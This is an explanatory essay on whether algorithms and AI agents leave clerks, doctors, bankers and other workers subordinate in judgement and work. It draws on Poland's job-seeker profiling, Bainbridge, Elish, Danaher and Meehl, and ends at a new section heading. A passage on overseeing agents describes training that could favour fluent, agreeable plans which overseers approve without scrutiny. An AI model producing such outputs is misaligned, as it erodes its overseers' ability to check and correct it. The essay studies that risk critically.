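# Does advanced AI leave people subordinate to algorithms in judgement and work?

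## What it means to be subordinate to an algorithm

Banks, hospitals, employers and governments use algorithms to score loan applicants, flag tumours on scans, set shifts and decide who receives public help. In this debate, an algorithm is any automated procedure that scores, recommends, decides or assigns, from a simple points formula to a large AI model. A person usually keeps the formal authority, as when a doctor signs a diagnosis or an official signs a benefit decision. Philosophers, lawyers, sociologists and computer scientists disagree about how much this authority matters once software does most of the analysis, and some of them describe the people who sign as subordinate to the algorithm. Subordination here means an ongoing arrangement in which the algorithm's output determines what a person concludes or does, regardless of their formal authority.

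Poland's job centres came close to such an arrangement between 2014 and 2019. They had too little money to help every unemployed person, so the government introduced a scoring system that sorted people into three profiles. A clerk entered eight facts at registration, including age, gender, disability and length of unemployment, and filled in the rest of the 24 data points during an interview at the computer. The questions sounded open, but the clerk had to match each reply to a list, and the main obstacle to finding work had to be recorded as one of 22 preset answers. Each entry earned between 0 and 8 points, and the total determined the person's profile, according to GISWatch, a civil-society report series on digital rights. The profile determined what help the person could apply for. About 30% of people fell into the third profile, meant for those with serious difficulties such as chronic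 illness or addiction, and in practice job centres offered them little.

The software calculated a profile, and the clerk made the final decision to accept or refuse it. Early statistics in *Poland*, an account of the scheme by the Berlin watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, show that clerks refused in just under 1 case in 100. The main reason they refused so rarely was that they lacked the time to think a case through. They also feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned the decision.

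The low figure proves little by itself. If the score had been right 99 times in 100, a good clerk would have refused it about as rarely. The Polish case is a plausible example of subordination because of the clerks' reasons for accepting the score and the job centres' low opinion of the tool. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. But the same software could leave clerks subordinate in some offices and not in others. In many offices the computer's answer was final, while in others staff treated it as one part of a wider assessment, and some clerks adjusted the result to suit the person in front of them. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) traces the clerks' capacity to oversee the algorithm to policy, organisational, professional and technological factors.

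### Judgement, work and institutions

Was the Polish clerk in control? The question runs together three others, and they have different answers.

In most Polish offices the points formula formed the judgement, because the clerk adopted the view of a person's prospects that it produced. Formal authority is a poor guide to who forms the judgement. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's public register of its AI systems, finds that decisions across the register remain with trained practitioners, who interpret what the systems produce. But many of those systems turn judgements that staff used to make from experience into fixed rules, features and thresholds, so an official can make every final decision and still be using categories that somebody else chose.

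An algorithm can direct work by determining which tasks a person does, in what order and how fast. This affects discretion, the room a worker or official has to decide how to do a task or settle a case. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management about the systems they used, and found that the software played three roles. For doctors it was an assistant, and the doctor made the diagnosis. For bankers it was an arbiter, because underwriting software approved or denied the loan and the banker had to explain the result to the customer. For workers in the management group it acted as a manager, by assigning tasks or producing recommendations that everyone expected them to follow. "It's like a new manager," said a crew member at a chain with automated scheduling. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common each role is,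 but they do show that software can take a decision away from a banker without directing the rest of the banker's work.

The people who control the wider institution choose the algorithm, write its rules and can switch it off. In Poland, that was the government. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* recounts that the government's supporters presented the algorithm as a way to standardise assessments across the country, after complaints that the old system left too much to frontline discretion. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, trace discrepancies between the law and the algorithm to decisions people made behind the scenes during its development. People also ended the scheme. The state audit office found that it was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, the Human Rights Commissioner took it to the Constitutional Court, the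 court ruled against it in 2018, and the government moved to abolish it by December 2019. It can therefore be right to say both that the algorithm ran the job centre and that the ministry did.

### When reliance becomes subordination

A pocket calculator is an awkward case for the definition of subordination, because its users always accept its answer to a sum like 387 times 46, yet nobody thinks accountants are subordinate to their calculators. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), a paper on why people defer to chatbots, suggests part of the explanation: relying on a technology is legitimate when the user understands well enough what it does and what it cannot do. The paper's example is a researcher who asks an AI model to summarise articles the researcher has already selected. The researcher has set the task, knows roughly where the model might go wrong and can check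 the summaries against the articles.

Advice is harder, because people often take it without being able to check it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) distinguishes two ways of taking advice from a system more reliable than oneself. In the first, which Lange calls AI preemptionism, the user replaces their own reasons with the system's verdict, on the grounds that mixing in a less reliable opinion can only lower accuracy. Lange prefers the second, in which the user treats the verdict as one weighty reason among others. The user still defers by default, but holds back when the question lies outside the domain where the system has proved reliable, there is evidence of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user knows something the system plausibly did not take into account.

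A doctor who followed Lange's rule might agree with the software almost as often as the Polish clerks did but, unlike the clerks, could stop deferring to it. Even a convinced preemptionist is not necessarily subordinate if they freely adopted the policy and can drop it when the software's record changes. Subordination depends on whether people keep their agency, which is their ability to form judgements and act on them for their own reasons. Four tests help to show whether an arrangement leaves that agency intact.

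Subordination to an algorithm depends partly on whether a person can override it by making a decision that departs from its recommendation. Some systems barely allow this. Two of the bankers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed described customers whose bankruptcies followed a medical-insurance problem or a natural disaster. The bankers thought the software failed to account for what mattered in these cases, but they had little means of recording the exception or changing the result. A third recalled being able to say only "I don't know man, I'm sorry" when one of two friends in very similar situations was approved and the other was denied.

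A person needs time, information and skill to disagree well with an algorithm. The Polish clerks had the refuse button but lacked the time. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that software that ranks paths or defines who counts as a good risk also shapes which options look realistic before anyone chooses. A person may therefore feel no pressure and still become "subordinated to the algorithm's optimization logic". Ji's point is right but hard to apply, because every form, textbook and senior colleague also narrows what people consider. It is strongest where the narrowing can be identified, as with the list of 22 answers.

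Whether people are subordinate to an algorithm depends partly on how much harder it is for them to disagree with it than to agree. A recruiting director told Lee and colleagues that once the AI recommendation is on the table, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." Lee and colleagues count a recommendation system as a manager when the organisation expects staff to follow it and anyone who departs from it must justify doing so. Having to justify some departures is reasonable. A supply-chain analyst in the same study complained that colleagues who ignore the system's output break the plan for everyone else. It becomes a problem when disagreeing is so much harder than agreeing that a tired or anxious employee will agree regardless of what they think of the case.

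Another test is whether the person can leave the arrangement. A Polish clerk could look for another job, but an unemployed person who needed support had no other formula to turn to. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska find that profiling shut large numbers of people out of employment programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal. Ji objects that research on oversight usually concentrates on the professional who operates the system and neglects the person whose life the decision affects. The objection is fair, so all four tests should be applied to both people. In Poland, the clerk passes the test of permission but does badly on time and cost, while the job seeker fails nearly every test.

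No single test can show whether people are subordinate to an algorithm, and the answer can gradually change even if the software doesn't, for instance when an office doubles its caseload.

### Terms for weak and strong oversight

Five terms recur in the evidence.

- Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Example: a driver follows the satnav past a sign saying that the road is closed.
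- A human in the loop is an arrangement in which a person must review or approve an automated output before it takes effect. Example: software drafts a loan refusal, and the bank sends nothing until an officer approves it.
- Nominal oversight is review by a person who lacks the time, information, skill or standing to change the outcome. Example: the same loan officer has forty seconds per file and cannot see the applicant's records.
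- Deskilling is the loss of an ability a person once had because a system now does the work that kept it in practice. Example: after years of reading scans that software has already marked, a radiologist misses tumours on an unmarked one.
- Algorithmic management is the use of software to do what managers did, such as assigning, monitoring, rating and disciplining work. Example: a warehouse system tells each picker which item to fetch next, times the trip and issues the warnings.

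Algorithmic management has spread beyond delivery apps and warehouses. *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, an OECD working paper, draws on a survey of more than 6,000 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States, and finds the tools already common in most of these countries. Managers often thought the tools improved their decisions, but they also reported unclear accountability and difficulty following the tools' logic, so they may do poorly on the second test themselves.

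### From scores to agents

The Polish formula added up points, whereas the AI of late 2026 can complete software tasks that take a skilled person many hours. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, expresses this as a time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes half the time. METR's running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, puts the horizon of GPT-5, an OpenAI model added in August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. On METR's original plot the horizon doubled every four months, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows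 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), changed the doubling time by less than 10%, though the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3. The measure does not translate into whole jobs because, as METR explains, most of its tasks are self-contained software problems with clear criteria for success, and ordinary work is messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that, at an 80% success rate, benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long as those based on OpenAI's and Google's data on work inside the two companies. Models are also weaker where the task calls for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, although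 the newest models had risen in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it.

Much of this capability reaches workplaces as AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks of many steps with little human direction. They change what a reviewer has to do. The Polish clerk compared one profile with one person across a desk, while someone who reviews an agent's work receives a finished product containing perhaps hundreds of choices, most of which the reviewer never saw. Suppose a task would have taken an expert 20 hours, the agent gets such tasks right half the time, and the reviewer has one hour. That is a twentieth of the time it would take to redo the work, and the reviewer must use it to determine whether the agent got this task right. The hour may be plenty if an automatic test exists, as it often does for code. Research plans and policy memos have no such test, and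 those are the tasks on which the models most need correcting.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026), a philosophical paper on whether AI systems can respond to norms, describes what happens when AI produces work faster and organisations respond by setting tighter quotas and time limits for the people who check it. Doctors, engineers and lawyers stop asking whether the work is right and start checking whether it has the expected features and format. Human oversight would then become nominal without anyone deciding that it should. An employer could avoid this by setting looser quotas that allow more time for review.

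### The positions and where they part

Four positions dominate the argument. The first, called the absorption of experts, is that experts keep their posts but come to work within the categories, pace and recommendations that a system sets. The second is that it is sensible to follow a better judge, whether that judge is a colleague or a machine. The third is that control lies with the employers and governments that buy the software and set its terms. The fourth is gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that humanity could lose influence over its economy, culture and states step by step, without a sudden AI takeover.

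The positions differ on five points. The first is whether people overrule algorithms well, because overrides are a weak safeguard if they usually make decisions worse. The second is whether relying on AI erodes skills, since a person who can no longer do a task can hardly check it. The third is whether workers under algorithmic management lose discretion or only follow an algorithm's rules instead of a manager's. The fourth is whether institutions can correct automated decisions before the harm is done. The Polish authorities took about five years to make such a correction. The fifth is whether law and design can give reviewers the time, information and standing they need to exercise real control.

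## The case that experts are absorbed into algorithmic processes

According to the absorption argument, experts can lose control of their decisions while they keep their jobs and titles and still sign off on them. The argument is a chain of steps drawn from the work of a computer scientist, a psychologist, an anthropologist, two philosophers and others, most of whom wrote about only one or two of the steps.

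1. An organisation encodes its experts' knowledge in a system, as categories, scores or a trained model.
2. The system's output becomes the default, the answer that stands unless somebody acts.
3. An expert who departs from the default has to justify it, while an expert who accepts it does not.
4. Managers set staffing and targets on the assumption that experts will mostly agree.
5. Experts get less practice at reaching their own conclusions, and their skill and confidence fall.
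6. The expert stays on mainly to carry responsibility for the result.

Steps 1, 3 and 4 are claims about organisations, which anyone with access to the office could check by reading its override forms and staffing plans. Step 5 is a claim about psychology. Step 2 involves both. An organisation creates a default by putting the software's answer on the screen first. Automation bias, which psychologists have measured in experiments, and anchoring, the pull of whatever answer a person sees first, then strengthen that default. Step 6 is about organisations and about how the press, the public and the courts assign blame.

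An expert can reach step 6 in two ways. Paperwork and quotas can leave experts no time to use skills they still have. Experts can also lose the ability to tell when the system is wrong, even if their caseload is light. A critic who showed that AI leaves skills intact would therefore have answered only the second problem.

### A reviewer with 160 files

Suppose a benefits office gives a reviewer an eight-hour day to check 160 files that software has already scored, or 3 minutes per file. Accepting a score takes no further work, but each override requires a written justification that takes 20 minutes. If the reviewer overrides 8 scores, writing the justifications takes 160 minutes and leaves 2 minutes to check each file.

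Each override reduces the time available for each file by 7.5 seconds. If the software is wrong about 16 files, a reviewer who corrected all of them would spend 320 minutes on forms and have one minute per file to find the errors. Making 24 overrides would leave no time to read anything. This limit would constrain even a reviewer who is allowed to disagree, has lost no skill and places no special trust in the software. A sensible reviewer therefore saves overrides for the worst cases. The manager then sees few overrides, concludes that the software is accurate and may raise the quota, which makes overriding even harder.

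The reviewer can spend more than the average time on hard files. If 120 of the files are easy and take a minute each, the 40 hard ones can get 9 minutes each, or 5 minutes if the reviewer also makes 8 overrides. That is workable, as long as the reviewer can tell within a minute which files are hard. The office could also easily give the reviewer more time per file. If the override form took two minutes, 8 overrides would leave 2.9 minutes per file. With the old form and a quota of 120 files, the reviewer could spend 3 minutes on each and still override 6, which is the same 5% rate.

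### Judgement against calculation

The early steps of the chain go back to Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wrote ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, contrasted Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics, with the programs on which governments and armed forces relied, such as the target selection systems used in Vietnam. Mathlab rested on explicit theories, so a user who thought its answer was wrong could dispute the mathematics behind it. The government and military programs were patchworks that teams had assembled over many years. By the time they came into use, most of their programmers had moved on and nobody understood the whole system. Officials were then applying rules that no one could state, and any large change was likely to break the system.

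Weizenbaum complained that policy makers had handed over their decisions while keeping up the illusion that they still made them. When his father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written", Weizenbaum could at least read the text, imagine its author and disagree. The Pentagon's systems had no author in that sense, so he concluded that nobody was responsible for what they produced. He also observed that "whoever dictates the questions in large part determines the answers." The Polish clerks' list of 22 preset obstacles is an example of this.

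Weizenbaum's 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, turns from what people can understand to what they ought to delegate. A Social Science Research Council summary of the same title explains the book's central distinction between deciding, which is a computation people can program, and choosing, which is the product of judgement. Judgement takes in emotion and other things outside mathematics. Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial and psychiatric decisions, perhaps even correct ones. *The Limits of Computation*, a study of ELIZA and its successors, quotes a passage in which he insists that people should still not give computers such tasks, because the machine would reach its answer on grounds no human being should accept. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) also quotes his view that some acts of thought "ought to be attempted only by humans."

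This is a moral claim, so a more accurate machine does not refute it. But the distinction does not clearly separate the decisions that need a human being from those that don't, and a person wrongly convicted by a compassionate judge could object that accuracy mattered more than compassion. Weizenbaum's factual predictions are easier to test. He thought that institutions could not abandon such systems once they depended on them. Poland abandoned its profiling scheme, but this is a weak counterexample because so many job centres had found the tool useless.

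Eisikovits (2023) extended the concern to everyday life in Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think*, calling the danger existential "in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense". Eisikovits argues that making judgements, such as whom to hire, who should get a loan or what to watch, is part of being human, and that people are likely to get worse at it the less they do it. On this view, humanity would survive, but its way of living would be poorer.

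The essay is partly out of date. In 2023 Eisikovits wrote that AI carried out specific tasks and was far from planning its way to a goal, but AI agents now do this. The essay's argument about judgement doesn't depend on that claim, and people can now hand over more judgements to AI. The argument's weak point is its assumption that nothing replaces a judgement people stop making. Someone who lets software choose the evening's film may turn their attention to something harder. The assumption is safer at work, where an employer can fill the freed time with more files.

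### The operator who only watches

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge offered an explanation for the loss of skill. She looked at industrial process plants and aircraft cockpits, where designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operator, which usually meant watching the machinery and taking over when it failed.

Taking over an automated process is hard. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may handle the controls like a novice, making the process swing back and forth around the target instead of bringing it to a new level with a few well-timed actions. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. And they lack a picture of what the plant has been doing, which operators of manual plants used to build up by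 coming in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift.

Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing them. Bainbridge's deepest objection is that the operator is given "an impossible task". A company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its decisions. The operator cannot redo the calculation in time and can only consider whether the result looks acceptable, using the same judgement that the company thought inadequate.

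For experts in offices and hospitals, the objection is strongest when the person and the system have the same data. A radiologist who looks at the same scan as a more accurate program has little basis for deciding which is right when they disagree. But a clerk who meets a job seeker in person may have information that the software lacks, and can then check its output even if the software is better at the task in general.

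Bainbridge also noticed that the first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand, so the new systems depended on skills that later operators would never acquire. An essay in Social Europe extends this point to ministries, courts and regulators. AI matches the output of junior staff most easily, so the first posts to go are the junior ones, where people learn judgement from their seniors. The institution does not notice the loss because it measures output, which holds up. Managers meet their budget targets, and nobody's objectives include making sure that staff could still do the work unaided in five years.

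This is a plausible account of incentives, but the essay gives no figure for lost jobs. Its one large figure comes from a British government trial in which an AI assistant saved 20,000 civil servants about 26 minutes each a day. A department could respond by cutting staff, as the essay warns. It could also use the time for scrutiny. In the office with 160 files, 26 minutes would be enough for one more override.

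### Who takes the blame

Weizenbaum thought responsibility would disappear, but Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, finds that it often falls on the nearest person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, an operator with limited control takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. The two views are compatible because a person can be blamed for a decision without being able to give the reasons for it.

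One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that measured the cooling water level directly, so the operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers reported human error, and a presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". The coverage gave less attention to the poor design of the control room and to the managers who had known about trouble with a clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running.

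The other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disengaged, and the pilots held the nose up when they needed to push it down. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft they monitored more than they flew. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, but not yet on this plane. Elish points out that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control, so under that standard only the pilot can have failed when the handover goes wrong.

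Elish does not claim that these operators made no mistakes, and notes that automation has made flying much safer overall. The study concerns how Americans perceive blame, which is different from legal liability, and a few famous accidents cannot show how often operators are blamed unfairly. In another of the study's cases, from the 1980s, a software error caused a radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, to give six patients massive overdoses, and the lawsuits and headlines focused on the manufacturer and the computer rather than the technician. Elish suggests this was because the overdoses became public slowly, after months of inquiry, and because the technician could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned.

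That comparison weakens step 6 for office work. Wrongful benefit refusals usually come to light over months and across many cases, as the Therac-25 overdoses did, and a pattern of errors across many officials suggests a fault in the system they share. A doctor who misses one tumour that the software also missed is in a position closer to the pilot's.

### Decisions that nobody can explain

The people experts make decisions about also have an interest in this. *The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part in and understand public decisions. The word does not imply that machines have seized power. Danaher distinguishes the worry that such systems collect data covertly from the worry that their workings are opaque to human reason, and the argument concerns the second.

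- Legitimate procedures for making public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
- Growing reliance on algocratic systems limits both.
- That reliance is therefore a threat to legitimate decision-making.

This argument is modelled on the philosopher David Estlund's case against epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Estlund argues that better judgement does not by itself give a group the right to rule, because people need reasons they can understand for the decisions that bind them.

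Danaher illustrates the threat with Amazon's warehouses, where software assigns each item to any free shelf. Everyone understands that the purpose is to save space and time, but workers need the software to find anything. Danaher fears that tax offices and courts could come to work the same way, through a series of changes that each make them more efficient. Human review offers limited protection because a reviewer cannot examine reasoning that no person can follow. Where trained specialists can follow it, judges and citizens have to take the specialists' word for it, which turns rule by algorithm into rule by an expert elite.

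Danaher argues that citizens need to know more than a system's general purpose, such as picking out likely tax evaders. He thinks people whom the state coerces should be able to question the factors behind the choice, if not every line of code. To the objection that the real power lies with the system's designers, he replies that even they may not understand it, and that rule by designers would also be illegitimate. The second reply is a substantial concession, because it makes the elite part of the problem.

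The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Few citizens understand how a tax office or an appeal court reaches its decisions today. Danaher accepts this and replies that such deference is a compromise people should overcome if they can. That is fair, but the objection then becomes that algorithms would worsen an existing problem. Any loss must be weighed against the benefits Danaher grants, such as catching tax evasion that understaffed agencies miss. Opacity may also matter mainly because it stops people from using other rights. If so, an agency could answer much of the objection by giving a checkable reason for each decision and offering an appeal that works, even if nobody understood the whole model.

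### Overseeing AI agents

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's irony to the supervision of AI agents. Their thesis is that "oversight degrades the overseer."

A person who works with an agent has to get a task done and also supervise how the agent does it. The agent asks for permission so often that the user stops paying attention to what they approve. Proper review would mean following the agent's written reasoning, the tools it picks, the data it passes to them and each change of plan, all of which appear faster than anyone can read. Experienced programmers cope by taking shortcuts. They assume that the agent will do what its plan says and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Meanwhile, they get less practice at the work that would let them spot a mistake.

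Mitchell and colleagues also add a loop from the end of the chain back to its beginning. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and often judge agents by signals such as user disapproval. A tired overseer may approve any plan with a fluent explanation. If developers count that approval as success, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next overseer less careful. Mitchell and colleagues compare this to what the writer Cory Doctorow calls "enshittification", the decay of platforms under bad incentives. They present the loop as a possibility and do not document a product in which all of it has occurred.

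The slogan also confuses harm from lack of practice with harm from reviewing. Most of the evidence behind it concerns people who stop doing a task because a machine does it. Someone who reviews an agent's code in the morning and writes code unaided in the afternoon oversees a lot but may lose little skill. If lack of practice does the damage, "automation degrades the overseer" would be more accurate, and the problem would be easier to treat.

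One of the three rival views that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the mental effects are modest and will fade as people adapt, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to assess, whereas with an agent the user authorises actions within a plan that is already running, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The contrast with search is good, but the evidence of lasting harm is weaker. It includes users' own reports of failing attention and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI, and neither shows that professionals become worse at catching errors.

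No interface can correct a mismatch between the reviewer's skills and the work, though others see the whole matter as a problem of tools that better explanations and fuller logs will solve. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with them. But an explanation helps only someone who reads it critically, and a wrong one can mislead. In the office with 160 files, clearer explanations might save some of the 3 minutes, but they would not affect the 20.

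The boldest rival view is that oversight will become obsolete as developers align AI systems better with human wishes. Mitchell and colleagues object that nobody has demonstrated the advances this would need, and that training on users' preferences is a poor substitute for oversight, because users like fluent, agreeable answers even when these make them rely on the system too much. The objection is strong against any plan to align AI through user ratings, but weaker where outsiders can compare the system's decisions with what actually happened, as they can with weather forecasts, because the case for trusting the system then doesn't depend on what users like.

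### Where the chain could break

As with the Polish clerks, a low override rate cannot settle the matter, so each step needs its own test.

Encoding expertise does little harm if experts can still change the categories. An investigator could ask who may alter the rules and how often staff proposals succeed. *The Limits of Computation* quotes Weizenbaum conceding that even huge computer systems need not be incomprehensible if they rest on robust theories.

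Workers sometimes reject an automated default. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. An office could test how much a default influences its reviewers by having some of them record their own decision before they see the software's. If they agree with the software about as often as colleagues who see its answer first, the default has little influence.

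Step 3, the burden of justification, is the easiest to check, because overrides and acceptances can be timed. If an override takes no longer than an acceptance, and supervisors do not hold overrides against people, the step fails and so does the calculation based on the 160 files.

Heavy workloads may not make people more likely to agree with an algorithm, although the absorption argument assumes they do. Bainbridge quotes an earlier finding that people left most task assignment to the computer when their workload was light, and overrode it much more often when their workload was heavy. The finding is old and comes from a different kind of work, but it suggests that busy people may still trust themselves more than the machine when intervening is easy. Mitchell and colleagues propose some signs that would support the absorption argument, such as review times that shrink while approval rates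 stay the same, or that don't grow when cases become more complex.

The most useful test for loss of skill is to plant errors. Suppose a reviewer overrides 5% of ordinary files in January and 2% in June, and each month the office secretly adds 20 files with known mistakes. If the reviewer catches 18 of them both times, overrides probably fell because the software improved. If the catch falls from 18 to 9, the reviewer's performance has changed, and a second trial with ten unhurried minutes per file would help show why. A return to 18 would suggest time pressure, while a score still at 9 would suggest lost skill or attention. An essay in Social Europe proposes a related measure for whole institutions, a "dependency index" that tracks the gap between what staff can do with the system and without it. According to the essay, almost no institution records one.

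To test whether experts absorb the blame when a system fails, investigators can check whom employers discipline and claimants sue, and whether that person could have prevented the failure. If blame usually falls on the manufacturer or the agency, as it did on the maker of the Therac-25, the expert is not absorbing it.

All six steps could be true of a hospital whose patients were better off than before. Better outcomes would not answer Weizenbaum's objection, which was to the grounds of the decision. Bainbridge, and Mitchell and colleagues, worry mainly about errors that nobody is left to catch, so the strength of their case depends on how often the system is wrong and whether the expert would have been right.

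## The case for following algorithms when they judge better

Psychologists have compared experts with algorithms for about a century, and in most comparisons the algorithm predicted at least as well as the expert. Many of these algorithms were points formulas as simple as the one in Poland's job centres. Supporters of deference, the policy of following a more reliable adviser, conclude that a doctor or judge who overrules a better formula will usually harm the people who depend on the decision. They think an expert can follow a formula's answer and still be doing the job properly.

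### Formulas against experts

One of the earliest comparisons concerned parole. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the parole board in Illinois and drew up 21 factors, such as a prisoner's age, type of offence and work history. He scored each prisoner 1 or 0 on each factor and added up the points. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, only one committed another crime, while 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points did. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) compares the formula's predictions with those of two prison psychiatrists. Its predictions that a man would keep to his parole were right 86% of the time, against 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. Its predictions of a violation were right 51% of the time, against 30% and 51%. The formula did little better than the better psychiatrist on each question, but it produced a prediction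 for every prisoner, while the psychiatrists marked some as uncertain.

The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such studies in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He required that the question have a short list of possible answers, that the expert and the formula receive the same facts, and that success be measured over many cases. Under those conditions the formula was seldom worse and often much better. Meehl never proposed to abolish clinicians, though critics often thought he did, and he considered them indispensable for open-ended questions. A 1966 review by the psychologist Jack Sawyer relaxed the condition of equal information and found no advantage even for clinicians who had interviews that the formula lacked. So meeting the job seeker would not necessarily make a Polish clerk's judgement better than the formula's.

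*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and about as well in most of the others. When the two are equally accurate, there is still a case for using the formula if it costs less than an expert's time.

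The formula doesn't even have to be a good one. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed in 1979 that crude formulas could beat trained judges. For graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon, Dawes put three facts on a common scale (an admissions test score, undergraduate grades and how selective the student's college was) and added them with equal weight. The total had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings that teachers later gave the students, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 would be none. The admissions committee's own ratings managed 0.19, although that figure comes from only 23 of the 111 students. Dawes reports the same pattern elsewhere:

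| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formula imitating the judges | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis (29 clinical psychologists) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| First-year grades (80 Illinois graduate students) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| First-year grades (41 Oregon graduate students) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings (Oregon admissions committee) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

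Two of the four groups of judges were students, so the table is weaker evidence about experts than it looks. Even the best formula also predicted poorly, leaving most of the differences between people unexplained. Dawes answered that life is hard to predict, and that people resist formulas partly because a low correlation makes this obvious.

### Why a simple formula wins

The imitation formulas are a clue to why algorithms can judge better. Researchers worked out from a judge's past ratings how much weight the judge gave each fact, then applied those same weights to every case. In all four comparisons, the imitation predicted better than the judges it copied. Random weights did about as well as the imitations, as long as each fact counted in the right direction. The judges' particular weights therefore added little, and the gain came from treating the same facts the same way each time.

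Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing what information to look for but bad at combining it. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded the features they saw, and rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the features they had recorded did.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in their 2021 book *Noise*, use that word for unwanted variation between judgements that ought to agree. American courts show it in two forms, according to the economist Mullainathan: different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and a single judge varies from day to day. Noise is separate from bias, which is an error in a consistent direction, and both add to the total:

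average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the right sentence for an offence is five years, and one judge gives three while another gives seven. Their average is correct, so the bias is zero, but each sentence is two years out and the average squared error is 4. A formula that gave everyone six years would have a bias of 1, no noise, and a squared error of 1. It would be more accurate than the judges but would punish every defendant too harshly, which is a reason to look at the direction of a formula's errors as well as their size.

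Recht gives a more general proof. Suppose that 30% of a group of people who look identical in the data will reoffend. A forecast's score is the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 for a new offence, 0 for none), so lower is better. If *q* is the true rate in the group and *p* is the forecast, the average score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term is unavoidable, and the second is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Forecasting 30% for everybody scores 0.21 on average. Forecasting 10% for some and 50% for others, without knowing who is more likely to reoffend, scores 0.25.

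A forecaster may know something relevant that a formula leaves out. Meehl's example was a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the 90%. But Meehl said that experts who claim a case is different should keep a record of how often they are right. On yes-or-no questions, overriding a formula improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are correct. Suppose a formula gets 80 of 100 cases right and an expert overrides it in 10. If six of the overrides are correct, the total rises to 82, and if four are correct, it falls to 78. An expert who picked the 10 cases at random could expect to lower it to 74.

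Recht nevertheless calls the contest a rigged game. He argues that a statistical rule wins almost by definition once everyone agrees to judge by averages, on questions already simplified to fit a machine, and that the person being judged cares more about their own case than about the average. This is a fair warning about which questions to hand over, but a less persuasive objection to using averages at all. A patient who doesn't know which of two diagnostic methods will fail in their own case has good reason to choose the one that fails less often.

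### Bail in New York

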